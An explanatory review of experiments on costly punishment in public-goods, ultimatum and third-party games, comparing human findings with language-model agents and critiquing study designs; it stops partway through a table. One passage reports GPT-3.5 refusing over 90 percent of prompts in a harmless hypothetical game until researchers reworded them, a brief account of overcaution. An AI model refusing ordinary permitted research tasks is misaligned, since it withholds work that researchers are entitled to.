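# Sanctioning and punishment by language-model agents in multi-agent games

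## Public-goods games, costly punishment and what people do

Researchers study sanctioning among language-model agents by having several copies of a language model play a game in which each copy can pay to lower another player's earnings. They record whom the copies punish, how often and at what cost. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, and it becomes an agent when its replies count as actions (here, moves in the game). Part of the interest is practical, since companies increasingly let models act on their own alongside other models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask whether such agents would spend their own resources to keep a group cooperating. Other researchers want to use models as cheap substitutes for human subjects, and Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tests whether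 models play as people do.

Economists originally designed these games for people, and researchers usually compare a model's results with those of human players. In this literature, a sanction is any reward or penalty that one player gives another for its conduct, and punishment is a penalty. Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own earnings to reduce another player's.

### The public-goods game

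In a public-goods game each of n players receives y tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. All decide at the same time. If gᵢ stands for the contribution of player i, that player earns

πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), where 0 < a < 1 < na.

The first part, *y* − *gᵢ*, is what the player kept. The second is the player's share of the project, which pays every member *a* tokens for each token contributed. Because *a* is below 1, a player who contributes one more token loses 1 − *a*, whatever the others do. The group as a whole gains *na* − 1, which is positive because *na* is above 1. A free rider is a player who contributes little or nothing and still takes a share.

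Some experimenters write the same rule by multiplying the pot by α and dividing it equally, so that a = α/n. For a given α, the return on a token then depends on the size of the group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use a multiplier of 1.6, which returns 0.4 per token in a group of four but only about 0.23 when all seven of their agents share one pot.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) uses n = 4, y = 20 and a = 0.4, and later experimenters have often kept these numbers. Suppose three players contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The project then holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24. Each contributor ends with 24 tokens, while the free rider, who also kept the original 20, ends with 44.

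Adding a second stage lets players see who gave what and spend tokens to reduce each other's earnings. Each token spent removes three. If each of the three contributors spends 3 tokens to remove 9, the free rider loses 27.

| What happens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
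| Three contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| The same, and each contributor spends 3 to remove 9 | 21 | 17 | 80 |

The free rider now ends with less than the contributors, and with much less than the 32 tokens it would have earned by contributing fully. But the punishment has destroyed 36 tokens, leaving the group with the same total as if nobody had contributed. The contributors also spent more than they needed to. Free riding earned 12 tokens more than contributing would have (44 against 32), so a fine of 12, at a total cost of 4, would have been enough to cancel the gain.

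### Why a self-interested player does not punish

In the last round, a player who cares only about her own earnings will not punish a free rider, because a fine costs her tokens and there is no later round in which the free rider could behave better. The other players can foresee this, so the threat of a fine does not deter them from free riding, and they contribute nothing in that round. In the round before, a fine cannot change what will happen next, so nobody punishes then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Economists call this argument backward induction, and it predicts that self-interested players who all know each other to be self-interested will never contribute and never punish.

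The argument depends on players knowing which round is last. If play may continue, fining a free rider can increase the punisher's own earnings. A free rider who switches to contributing all 20 tokens brings every other member 8 more tokens a round (0.4 × 20), so a contributor who spent 3 tokens on fines to cause the switch is ahead one round later.

Even then, she would do better if others paid for the punishment. Suppose one of the three contributors in the example keeps her tokens while the other two punish. The free rider loses 18 and ends with 26, still less than the 32 from contributing. The contributor who didn't punish has 24 tokens, and the two punishers have 21 each. Punishment is itself a public good, because everyone gains from the better conduct that follows, but each member gains by leaving others to pay for it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a second-order dilemma,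 since it repeats the original game's problem at the level of punishment.

### Kinds of punishment, and the commons

Second-party punishment comes from a player who was wronged. A contributor who fines a free rider in a public-goods game is a second party, because every other member loses 0.4 tokens for each token the free rider withholds. Third-party punishment comes from an observer whose earnings the wrong did not affect. To study it, experimenters add a player who watches others play and can spend tokens on fines.

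Antisocial punishment is the punishment of players who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, compare the punished player's contribution with the punisher's, not with the group's average. A player who gave 5 tokens and fines one who gave 8 has punished antisocially, even if the other two members gave 20 each.

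In a common-pool resource game, players choose how much to take from a shared stock rather than how much to give. The stock, such as a fishery, regrows but collapses if users take too much. For example, four fishers might share a lake that holds 80 tonnes of fish, where whatever they leave at the end of a month doubles, up to 80 again. They can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If one of them takes 20, only 30 tonnes remain, the stock recovers to 60, and the sustainable catch drops from 40 tonnes a month to 30. The overfisher gains 10 tonnes at once and bears a quarter of the later loss. The harm outlasts the round, unlike in the basic public-goods game, where every round begins with fresh tokens. As in that game, experimenters add punishment by letting users pay to fine one another after they see the catches.

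### What people do

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner let people impose such a fine in a repeated common-pool game in 1992. They were mainly interested in how the chance to punish works together with face-to-face talk beforehand. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in the working-paper version of their own study, say that the same people stayed together throughout the 1992 game, did not know how many rounds they would play, and could build individual reputations. The players punished each other and chose their targets by reputation. But under those conditions a selfish player also has reason to punish, because the punisher benefits in later rounds if the target reforms.

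Fehr and Gächter tried to remove that reason. They recruited 112 students, none of them economists, at the University of Zurich in early 1996. Everyone knew that each game would last exactly ten rounds. In the "partner" sessions the same four people stayed together, while in the "stranger" sessions a computer reshuffled 24 people into new groups of four each round. The screen listed the other members' contributions in random order so that nobody could follow one person from round to round. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and some played the rounds with punishment first. The instructions referred to punishment only as assigning "points".

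Each point removed a tenth of the target's first-stage earnings, and the price rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. Under this schedule, three points from each contributor in the worked example would cost each of them 4 tokens and cut the free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 4.4. The effect of a given outlay depends on the price the experimenter sets, so it is unsafe to compare spending across studies without checking the rules.

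The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows in Fehr and Gächter's published article:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the partners gave everything they had, while 53 percent of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. Each token a player gave below the others' average raised the fine by about 0.24 points among strangers and 0.42 among partners. Among partners, 89 percent of those fined for giving less than the maximum gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average.

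The working paper puts the loss from punishment in the first round at roughly 40 percent of what groups earned without it. Partner groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round, but stranger groups did so only in the last two. Whether punishment benefits a group in a ten-round experiment therefore depends a good deal on how many rounds are counted.

Fehr and Gächter ran two further sessions in which no two people ever met twice, to check whether the strangers had been punishing in the hope of meeting a reformed free rider again. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the stranger sessions, and players still punished in the final round, when selfish players would be predicted never to do so. Fehr and Gächter explain the punishment by anger. They asked people who had not taken part to imagine that they had given 16 francs to the project, that two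 others had given 14 and 18, and that a fourth had given 2. Asked to rate their negative feelings towards the fourth person from 1 to 7, these people gave an average of 5.7. When the imagined contributions of the first three were only 5, 3 and 7, the average fell to 3.8. These answers about a hypothetical case fit the explanation but do not prove that anger drove the fines in the laboratory.

The two economists published a second experiment in 2002 with the same general result. Cooperation flourished when people could punish and broke down when they could not. The economists used the term altruistic punishment for punishment that costs the punisher and yields no material gain. The term refers only to these payoffs and does not imply that the punisher means well.

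In a later public-goods experiment, reported in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, 83 of 116 people (72 percent) punished at least once. People who gave more than their group's average handed out about two and a half times as much punishment as those who gave less, and received less than a third as much. The share of people who ever punish is normally far higher than the punishment rate, which is the share of all opportunities in which a player punishes, so comparisons between people and models need to use the same measure for both.

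The standard results on third-party punishment come from experiments that Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004. In one of them, player A had 100 points and could give up to 50 to player B, who had none. Player C, who had 50 points, watched and could spend them to punish A. Each point C spent reduced A's earnings by three. At each level of giving below an equal split, about 60 percent of the 22 people in C's position punished A. When A gave nothing, they spent 14 points on average, which reduced A's earnings by 42. That left A with 58 points, more than the 50 A would have had after an equal split.

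In a second experiment, C watched two players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses to cooperate or defect and earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Of 24 observers, 46 percent punished a defector whose partner had cooperated, and 21 percent punished a defector whose partner had also defected. Hardly any punished cooperators. A single overall punishment rate would not show how much the response to defection depended on what the other player had done.

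Fehr and Fischbacher also directly compared punishment by victims with punishment by outsiders. For every 10 points a giver fell short of an equal split, the victim removed 13.6 points and an outsider removed 6.2. Stinginess was therefore still profitable when only an outsider could punish, but not when the victim could. Carpenter and Matthews point out in *Norm Enforcement* that third-party punishment may appear weak only because there was a single third party. Two outsiders who each punished at the measured rate would remove 12.4 points for every 10 withheld, enough to make stinginess unprofitable.

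The participants in the partner and stranger sessions and in the third-party experiments were all students in Zurich. Herrmann and colleagues ran one public-goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 participant pools around the world. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, with the same 20 tokens and 0.4 return, and each token spent on punishment removed three from the person punished. Punishment of free riders differed only weakly between pools, but there were very large differences in antisocial punishment, which is the punishment of people who gave as much as the punisher or more. People in Boston almost never punished this way, while in some other pools, most of all Muscat and Athens, they punished high contributors about as harshly as free riders.

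Contributions varied accordingly, from 29 percent of the endowment in the least cooperative pool to 90 percent in the most cooperative. The more antisocial punishment a pool had, the less its low contributors raised their contributions after being fined (a rank correlation of −0.87 across the 16 pools). Revenge accounts for part of the antisocial punishment. Across all pools, people who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, although they never learned who had fined them. Most of the earlier evidence for altruistic punishment came from pools that were exceptional in having little antisocial punishment.

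*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* extends the evidence beyond students to 15 diverse populations. All of them showed some willingness to pay to punish others as unequal behaviour increased, but how willing they were varied widely. Researchers who find that a model punishes "like humans" therefore need to specify which human population they are comparing it with.

### How a language model plays

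A model plays these games by reading and writing text. A program written by the researchers sends it a prompt containing the rules, the player's endowment, what has happened so far and a request for a decision. The program then extracts the decision from the reply (for example, "contribute 15" or "assign 3 points to player B"), calculates everyone's earnings from the payoff formula, and adds the results to the next prompt. The model keeps no memory between prompts, so it can use only the history that the researchers include.

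Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted their game from an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people chose between groups with and without sanctions. They ask each agent to justify its decisions, and they show it the decisions, reasons and results from its previous five rounds, along with anonymous records of what the other players did. They relabel the players every round, much as Fehr and Gächter shuffled the columns on the screen, and the agents cannot talk to one another.

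The same prompt can produce different moves because a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely option. Near zero, the answers to a given prompt hardly vary, so agents in the same position act almost identically. Teo had models from the open-weight Qwen 2.5 family play the game of Herrmann and colleagues at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.3, and found that first-round contributions varied more at higher temperatures.

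That spread has a different origin from the spread among people. Teo ran 24 groups of four agents in each condition to match the 96 students in Herrmann's St. Gallen sample. Some of those students were habitual punishers and some were not, but the agents were all instances of one model, and temperature alone does not give them stable differences in character. If 30 percent of such agents punish in the first round, the figure is how often one model, under one prompt, produces a punishing answer. The difference also affects what should count as one independent observation.

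Language models also play without real money. The Zurich students earned an average of 41 Swiss francs, about 32 dollars at the time, and each fine they imposed reduced their earnings. For a model, punishing only lowers a number in a later prompt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately don't tell the agents what to aim for, so their prompts don't state that more tokens are better. Punishment is still costly under the rules of the game, but the experimenter has to infer from a model's moves whether it gives the cost any weight.

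## One-shot tests of second-party and third-party punishment

The simplest way to test whether a language model will pay to punish someone is to describe a wrong that has already happened and ask the model for a single decision about how to respond. The researcher doesn't need a group of interacting agents and can repeat the question a hundred times at little expense. Economists call a game one-shot when the players meet only once.

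Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, put questions of this kind to ten models. Their title comes from a 2012 study in which people who decided quickly cooperated more than those who took their time. To test whether deliberation also makes language models less cooperative and less willing to punish, they compared five pairs of models. Each pair consists of a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and a model that answers more or less directly. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, dates from May 2024, and the newest from the spring of 2025.

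### Three games with different payoffs

In the ultimatum game, a partner starts with 100 points and offers some of them to the model, which starts with none. If the model accepts, both keep their shares. If it refuses, both get nothing. Li and Shirado asked the model for the smallest offer it would accept, rather than showing it a particular offer. A player who cared only about its own points would accept anything above zero, so a model that sets a higher minimum is willing to give up more to deprive a stingy partner of the rest. For example, a model with a minimum of 20 would refuse an offer of 10, so it would forgo 10 points and its partner would forgo 90.

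In the second-party game, the model and its partner each have 100 points, and each can give the other 50, which double when transferred. The model then learns that it gave the points and its partner did not. It can spend 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, or do nothing.

The third-party game has three players with 100 points each. Player B takes from player C, who loses 50 points while B gains 30. The model is the third player. It has lost nothing, and can again spend 6 points to remove 30 from B.

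| | Model | Wrongdoer | Player C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-party game, if both had given | 150 | 150 | – |
| After the partner gives nothing | 50 | 200 | – |
| After the model punishes | 44 | 170 | – |
| Third-party game, if B had taken nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After B takes | 100 | 130 | 50 |
| After the model punishes | 94 | 100 | 50 |

The fine is the same in both games, but it cancels the gain from taking only in the third-party game, where it returns B to 100 points. In the second-party game, the partner still has 170 points after the fine, 20 more than by giving.

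The prompts describe the other player only as a partner or participant, so these tests do not show whether a model treats people and AI systems differently. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) examines this question by varying the opponent in the ultimatum game.

### Victims and observers

Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times with each model. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the model that answers directly, and the figure after it is for the reasoning model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, both figures come from the same model, with extended thinking off before the arrow and on after it.

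| Pair | Smallest acceptable offer (average, out of 100) | Second-party punishment (of 100 trials) | Third-party punishment (of 100 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
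| Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

Answers in the ultimatum game varied a good deal around their averages. The standard deviation of o1's answers was 14.2 points, twice their average, so most of the answers must have been low and a few much higher.

GPT-4o punished in 13 of 100 trials when it was the victim and in 98 when someone else was. o1 punished in 4 and 59. The gap was weaker in the other model families. No model punished more often as a victim than as an observer, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash punished equally often, with 100 in both games. Fehr and Fischbacher found the opposite among students in Zurich, where victims removed more than twice as many points as outsiders did for the same stinginess.

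The two games differ in too many ways besides who is wronged to show that GPT-4o defends others more readily than itself. Player B takes someone's points, whereas the partner in the second-party game fails to give. A player who wants the fine to cancel the wrongdoer's gain can do that against B but not against the partner. The victim has only 50 points left, so imposing the fine uses 12 percent of its points, compared with 6 percent for the observer. The second-party partner can also impose a fine at the same moment, but the prompt does not give B that option. An experiment to isolate the effect of being the victim would have to keep the wrong, the fine and the starting points the same and change only who is wronged.

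The second-party game is also odd because the model never decides whether to give 50 points. The prompt states that it already has. In a prisoner's dilemma from the same experiments, where each player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner who would receive double, DeepSeek-R1 kept its points in all 100 trials. In the second-party game, it therefore has to respond to a betrayal of generosity that it did not show when it had the choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

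### Whether reasoning lowers punishment

Li and Shirado write in their abstract that reasoning models consistently reduce cooperation and norm enforcement. Their results support the claim about cooperation. In all five model families, the reasoning model gave less when dividing 100 points and cooperated less often in the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge that the effect on punishment varies. Second-party punishment fell in every family, but third-party punishment fell in three and rose in two, DeepSeek and Claude. The smallest acceptable offer also fell in those three families and rose in DeepSeek and Claude, more than doubling in DeepSeek.

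The two increases in third-party punishment are small, from 95 to 100 of 100 trials for DeepSeek and from 97 to 100 for Claude. If both models in a pair had the same underlying punishment rate, a gap as large as DeepSeek's would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and one as large as Claude's about 8% of the time. All five models that answer directly punished in at least 95 of 100 trials, so the rates could rise by at most 5 trials but could fall much further.

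The differences are also hard to attribute to reasoning alone, because GPT-4o and o1 are separate products, released seven months apart, and OpenAI may have changed other things in training besides the length of the deliberation. The comparison is cleaner for Claude and Qwen, where the same model answers with extended thinking off or on. With thinking on, second-party punishment fell in both, by 18 trials in Claude and by 39 in Qwen, but third-party punishment rose from 97 to 100 in one and fell from 100 to 59 in the other.

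Li and Shirado manipulated reasoning directly in one experiment, but only for contributions to a public-goods game. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered at once and in 33 percent when the prompt made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by about 58 percent. They did not report a similar experiment with the punishment games, which would show whether longer deliberation also changes punishment within a single model.

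An earlier version of the paper covers four of the five families and gives the same rates for the OpenAI models. In it, Li and Shirado interpret o1's behaviour as withdrawal, meaning that o1 stops spending points on others, whether to give to them or to punish those who wrong them, but does not set out to harm anyone. This fits o1's results, since it contributed to the public good in only 20 of 100 trials and punished less than GPT-4o in all three games. Withdrawal doesn't explain the DeepSeek results, because those models defected almost constantly but were still willing to punish defectors. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed in 100 trials and never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it punished B in every trial of the third-party game. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and punished in 90 and 95 trials of the two fining games.

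### What a rate of 100 out of 100 can mean

Option A always meant punishing in the second-party and third-party games, and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 trials across these four games, which could reflect a strong norm of fairness or a habit of picking the first option. Li and Shirado list the possible effect of option order as a limitation of their study and recommend that later researchers shuffle the options. Order cannot explain all the results, since DeepSeek-V3 usually chose to punish but not to cooperate, and GPT-4o chose not to punish in 87 of 100 second-party trials.

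A more serious gap is that every punishment question described a wrong, never a partner who had given or a player B who had left C's points alone. Fehr and Fischbacher's observers hardly ever punished cooperators, which is part of the evidence that their fines were a response to defection. Without such a comparison, a punishment rate of 98 percent may partly reflect a tendency to choose the active option whatever the other player did.

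The models' punishment rates also can't be compared directly with those of people. The rate for both o1 and Qwen with extended thinking was 59 percent, close to the share of Fehr and Fischbacher's observers who punished an unequal split. But those observers paid real money, chose how much to spend and removed fewer points for each one they gave up. The models could impose only one size of fine, giving up one point for every five removed.

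### Six splits at ten prices

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) varied both the unfairness of a split and the number of points needed to punish it. In their version of the third-party game, player 1 divides 30 points that the two players earned together, and player 2 has to accept. The split ranges from an even 15:15 to 20:10 in one-point steps, with the larger share always going to player 1. An observer with 10 points can keep them all or give up the number set for that trial, from 0 to 9, to reduce player 1's earnings to zero. The six splits and ten punishment amounts make 60 trials, each with a new pair of players. Before and after deciding, the observer rates how pleasant and how intense their feelings are, each on a scale from −100 to 100.

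In the main study, 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with an average age of about 24 played the observer. The researchers compared them with 4,068 agents from only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, of which o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models. All four were queried in June and July 2025. Each model played the whole game 1,017 times, each time with a different persona, a character described in the prompt. Each persona matched one of the human participants in age, sex, home town and scores on five questionnaires, which covered, for example, depression and sensitivity to injustice. The prompt also told the model to forget that it was an AI and to be that participant. Follow-up experiments included another 142 people, bringing the human total to 1,159.

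People punished in 35 percent of trials on average, compared with 68 percent for o3-mini, 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 82 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 86 percent for GPT-3.5. DeepSeek-V3 came very close to punishing every unequal split and no equal one, whatever the price, a rule that would mean punishing in 50 of the 60 trials, or 83 percent.

The detail is more informative than the averages. The regression that compares the groups has a separate term for every combination of split and price, so adding up the terms gives the percentage of players who punished in each case:

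| | 15:15, free | 16:14, free | 20:10, free | 16:14, price 9 | 20:10, price 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 39 | 84 | 9 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 70 | 99 | 89 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 99 | 100 | 35 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 99 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 98 | 99 | 85 | 90 |

When punishment was free, moving one point from player 2 to player 1 raised DeepSeek-V3's punishment rate from 0 to 99 percent and o3-mini's from 1 to 99 percent. Among people, the same change raised the rate from 20 to 39 percent, and it kept rising as the split became more unequal. Liu and colleagues describe the models' response as a threshold between an equal split and any unfairness.

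The equal splits also supply the comparison that Li and Shirado's games lacked. The result is reassuring for DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, which almost never punished a player who had divided the points equally. GPT-3.5 punished such players 42 percent of the time when it gave up no points to do so, and 57 percent of the time when it had to give up 9 of its 10 points. Much of GPT-3.5's overall punishment rate therefore has little to do with enforcing fairness.

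### Where the threshold comes from

The instructions probably contributed to the jump. They told the models that giving player 2 exactly 15 may indicate a fair distribution, and that other allocations are not absolutely fair. The researchers describe these instructions as analogous to those people saw on screen, so the hint may not explain why people and models differ. But it effectively gives the threshold to a model that follows instructions closely. The result would be stronger if the same jump appeared when the prompt didn't mention fairness.

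Part of the contrast may also come from comparing a thousand people with four models. If each person had a different threshold, with one punishing from 16:14 upwards and another only at 20:10, the average would rise smoothly even though every individual behaved in an all-or-nothing way. A thousand copies of one model with roughly the same threshold would produce a sharp step. The figures are consistent with this. The standard deviation of individual punishment rates was 21 percentage points among people but only 3 for DeepSeek-V3, 5 for GPT-3.5 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Rates varied nearly as much for o3-mini as for people, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

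The personas produced most of that variety. When the researchers removed them, the standard deviations fell to 3 points or fewer in all four models, but the average rates changed only modestly. o3-mini's rose from 68 to 75 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 79 to 83. Without personas, both DeepSeek models punished 83 percent of the time with almost no variation, as a player who punished every unequal split would. Even with personas, all the models punished more often than people do. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 changed the two DeepSeek models' rates by at most one percentage point.

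The only available punishment also took away all of player 1's points. An observer who objected to a 16:14 split could not take just 2 points from player 1. Punishment left player 1 with nothing and player 2 with 14, which widened the gap from 2 points to 14. Even at 20:10, punishment reversed the 10-point gap without reducing it. An observer who wanted to bring the two players closer together therefore had no reason to punish in any of the 60 trials. The models were nearly certain to punish a 16:14 split, which shows that they were willing to penalise player 1 for the choice far out of proportion to the harm. The trials don't show how large a fine the models would have chosen themselves.

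### The response to cost

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are less sensitive than people to the price of punishing. This is clear for the most unequal split, 20:10, where raising the price from 0 to 9 points cut the punishment rate among people from 84 to 32 percent. DeepSeek-V3 punished every time at either price, and the rate for o3-mini, the most responsive of the four models, fell only from 100 to 82 percent.

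At 16:14, however, o3-mini's rate fell by 64 points, from 99 to 35 percent, while the rate among people fell by 30 points, from 39 to 9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 fell by 13 points and DeepSeek-V3 by 7. One of the two reasoning models thus gave the price considerable weight when the wrong was slight, and a general statement about language models would hide this difference.

GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose. At 16:14, its rate rose from 70 percent when punishment was free to 89 percent when it cost 9 points. No plausible account of fairness explains that pattern, and the prompt makes it harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 at first answered more than 90 percent of the prompts with a standard safety refusal, so the researchers added an instruction saying it was a fictional participant in a hypothetical task without real consequences. That instruction could explain indifference to the price, but not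 a higher rate of punishment at higher prices.

The stated stakes also differed between people and models. Human participants received 0.01 yuan per point, so even the most expensive punishment cost them less than a tenth of a yuan. The models' prompts gave the same quantities in dollars and promised to pay out the earnings. In most cases, people still responded more to the price of punishment than the models did, although it was tiny for people and nominally large for the models.

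Liu and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to predict each decision from the unfairness of the split, the price, and two ratings of feeling that the observer gave before deciding, then calculated how much each factor contributed to the predictions. The price accounted for 31 percent of the total contribution for people and between 11 and 28 percent for the models. But this ranking depends on the personas. Without them, the price's share for o3-mini rose from 27 to 44 percent, well above the human figure.

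### Asking for feelings raises punishment

All four models rated their feelings more negatively than people did after an unequal split, and in three of them the ratings were more strongly correlated with punishment than in people. Among unequal splits, with the price of punishing held constant, the correlation between how pleasant the reported feeling was and how often the player punished was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5.

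To find out whether the ratings influence the decisions, Liu and colleagues repeated the 60 trials without asking for them. The models punished less. At an average split and price, the coefficients of the regression imply roughly the following rates:

| | Without a request for feelings | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 68% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 92% |

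These are estimates from a statistical model, not raw counts, but the effect is large, especially for GPT-3.5, which rarely punished when it wasn't asked to rate feelings. Asking for these ratings also made the models less responsive to the cost of punishing. Since the main study always asked for them, the request must explain part of the high punishment and weak response to cost that it found.

People also punished more after being asked to rate their feelings, though the effect was modest. In a shorter version of the game, 76 people made five decisions without rating their feelings, ten with ratings and five more without. They punished more often in the middle stage than in the first, and the increase partly persisted into the last. Another 66 people solved simple sums instead of rating their feelings, and marked their answers on the same kind of grid. How often they punished did not change,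 so among people the effect seems to come from the question about feelings and not from the extra task.

The study reports no such control for the models, where one is needed at least as much. A language model writes its reply from left to right, and each word or number it writes affects what comes next. When it has to state its feelings first, starting with a strongly negative number makes it more likely to choose punishment. Asking it to write down any other judgement of the split before choosing might have the same effect.

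The sample answer in the prompt raises a more specific doubt. In the version with ratings, the sample showed a feeling of −33, then a decision to punish, then a feeling of +24. The sample in the version without ratings also showed a decision to punish, but no feelings. So only models in the version with ratings saw an example in which an unpleasant feeling led to punishment and punishment led to a pleasant feeling, the same pattern the study found in every model except GPT-3.5.

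Some of the models seem to have copied from the example, which gave the intensity of feeling after punishing as 47. The average intensity was 44 for GPT-3.5, 45 for DeepSeek-V3 and 46 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 24 for people. o3-mini averaged 14, so it did not simply repeat the number. A version with several sample lines, some showing a decision to accept, would help separate the effect of the question from the effect of the example.

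Liu and colleagues regard the experiment as the first causal evidence that emotion guides a language model's moral decisions. The experiment establishes that adding a request for ratings, together with this sample, causes more punishment. It does not establish whether the ratings reveal anything about a motive.

### Punishment with nothing to gain

The main advantage of a one-shot game is that it removes the selfish reason to punish. In the 60-trial game, punishing cannot benefit the observer later, because every trial has a new, unrelated pair of players and the observer has no share in their earnings. DeepSeek-V3 therefore had nothing to gain under the game's rules when it gave up 9 of its 10 points to punish a 20:10 split, as it did every time. Punishing was free in six trials, so the decisions in those trials were not costly punishment.

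The trials may not have been fully independent. After DeepSeek-R1 punished in one round, its written reasoning tended to be more negative in the next, and more negative language was associated with more punishment. The researchers found no such escalation among people. A model that answers 60 questions in sequence may be continuing a pattern from its earlier replies, even if each encounter is new under the rules.

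Li and Shirado ended each prompt by describing future interaction as uncertain, to avoid the drop in cooperation that often occurs when players know a round is the last. A model could therefore have punished to improve a partner's later behavior, or held back to avoid retaliation. Although their punishment rates come from a single decision, they do not isolate punishment that offers no future gain.

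Neither experiment gave the target a chance to respond. Player 1, player B and the partner who gave nothing exist only as descriptions in a prompt, so the model's decision can't change what they do. With people, much of the benefit or harm of punishment comes afterwards, when fined players contribute more or take revenge.

Li and Shirado also had models play a ten-round public-goods game with one another, without fines. Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained an average of 3,932 points, close to the maximum of 4,000, while groups of four o1 agents gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in the early rounds by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then reduced its contributions, and in groups with two agents of each kind, the cooperation rate fell from about 58 percent to below 50 percent. GPT-4o could respond to a free rider only by withholding contributions, which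 also hurt the other contributor. GPT-4o had paid to punish player B in 98 of 100 one-shot trials, but because the longer game had no fines, it is unknown whether GPT-4o would have fined o1 or whether o1 would have contributed more in response.

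## Repeated public-goods games with fines between players

A repeated game with fines can be used to study whether the target behaves differently after a fine and whether the group ends up richer, which a one-shot test leaves out. In each round, four agents first decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into the shared pot, with the same return of 0.4 as in Zurich. Each agent then sees what the others gave and decides how much to spend on fining each of them.

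At the usual price of one token for every three removed, it is easy to work out when fining pays for the group. Each contributed token raises the group's total earnings by 0.6 tokens, and each token spent on fines lowers them by 4. If the average player contributes *c* tokens in a round and spends *s* on fines, average earnings for the round are

20 + 0.6*c* − 4*s*.

So each token of fines has to bring about at least 6.7 tokens of extra contributions before the group gains anything.

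Four studies from 2025 and 2026 let every agent fine every other in a ten-round public-goods game. Teo used six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (B), the numbers set during training. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) included the game in a set of social experiments on twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) had four larger models play together in one group. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a price list close to Fehr and Gächter's, in which the first point costs 1 credit and removes 2 from the player fined.

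| | Models | Group | Same game without fines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 32B | Copies of one model | Yes |
| Bin Tareaf | Seven Qwen models, Gemma 2, Phi-3, Mistral, Llama 3.1, a small DeepSeek-R1 distillation | Copies of one model | Yes |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 | One of each | No |
| Liu, Shang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-4.7 Flash, Gemma 4 26B and 31B | Copies of one model | No |

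### Contributions with and without fines

Only Teo and Bin Tareaf can say what the option to fine does to contributions, because only they ran the game both ways. Teo compared average contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens, and took the human figures from published experiments:

| | Without fines | With fines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 |
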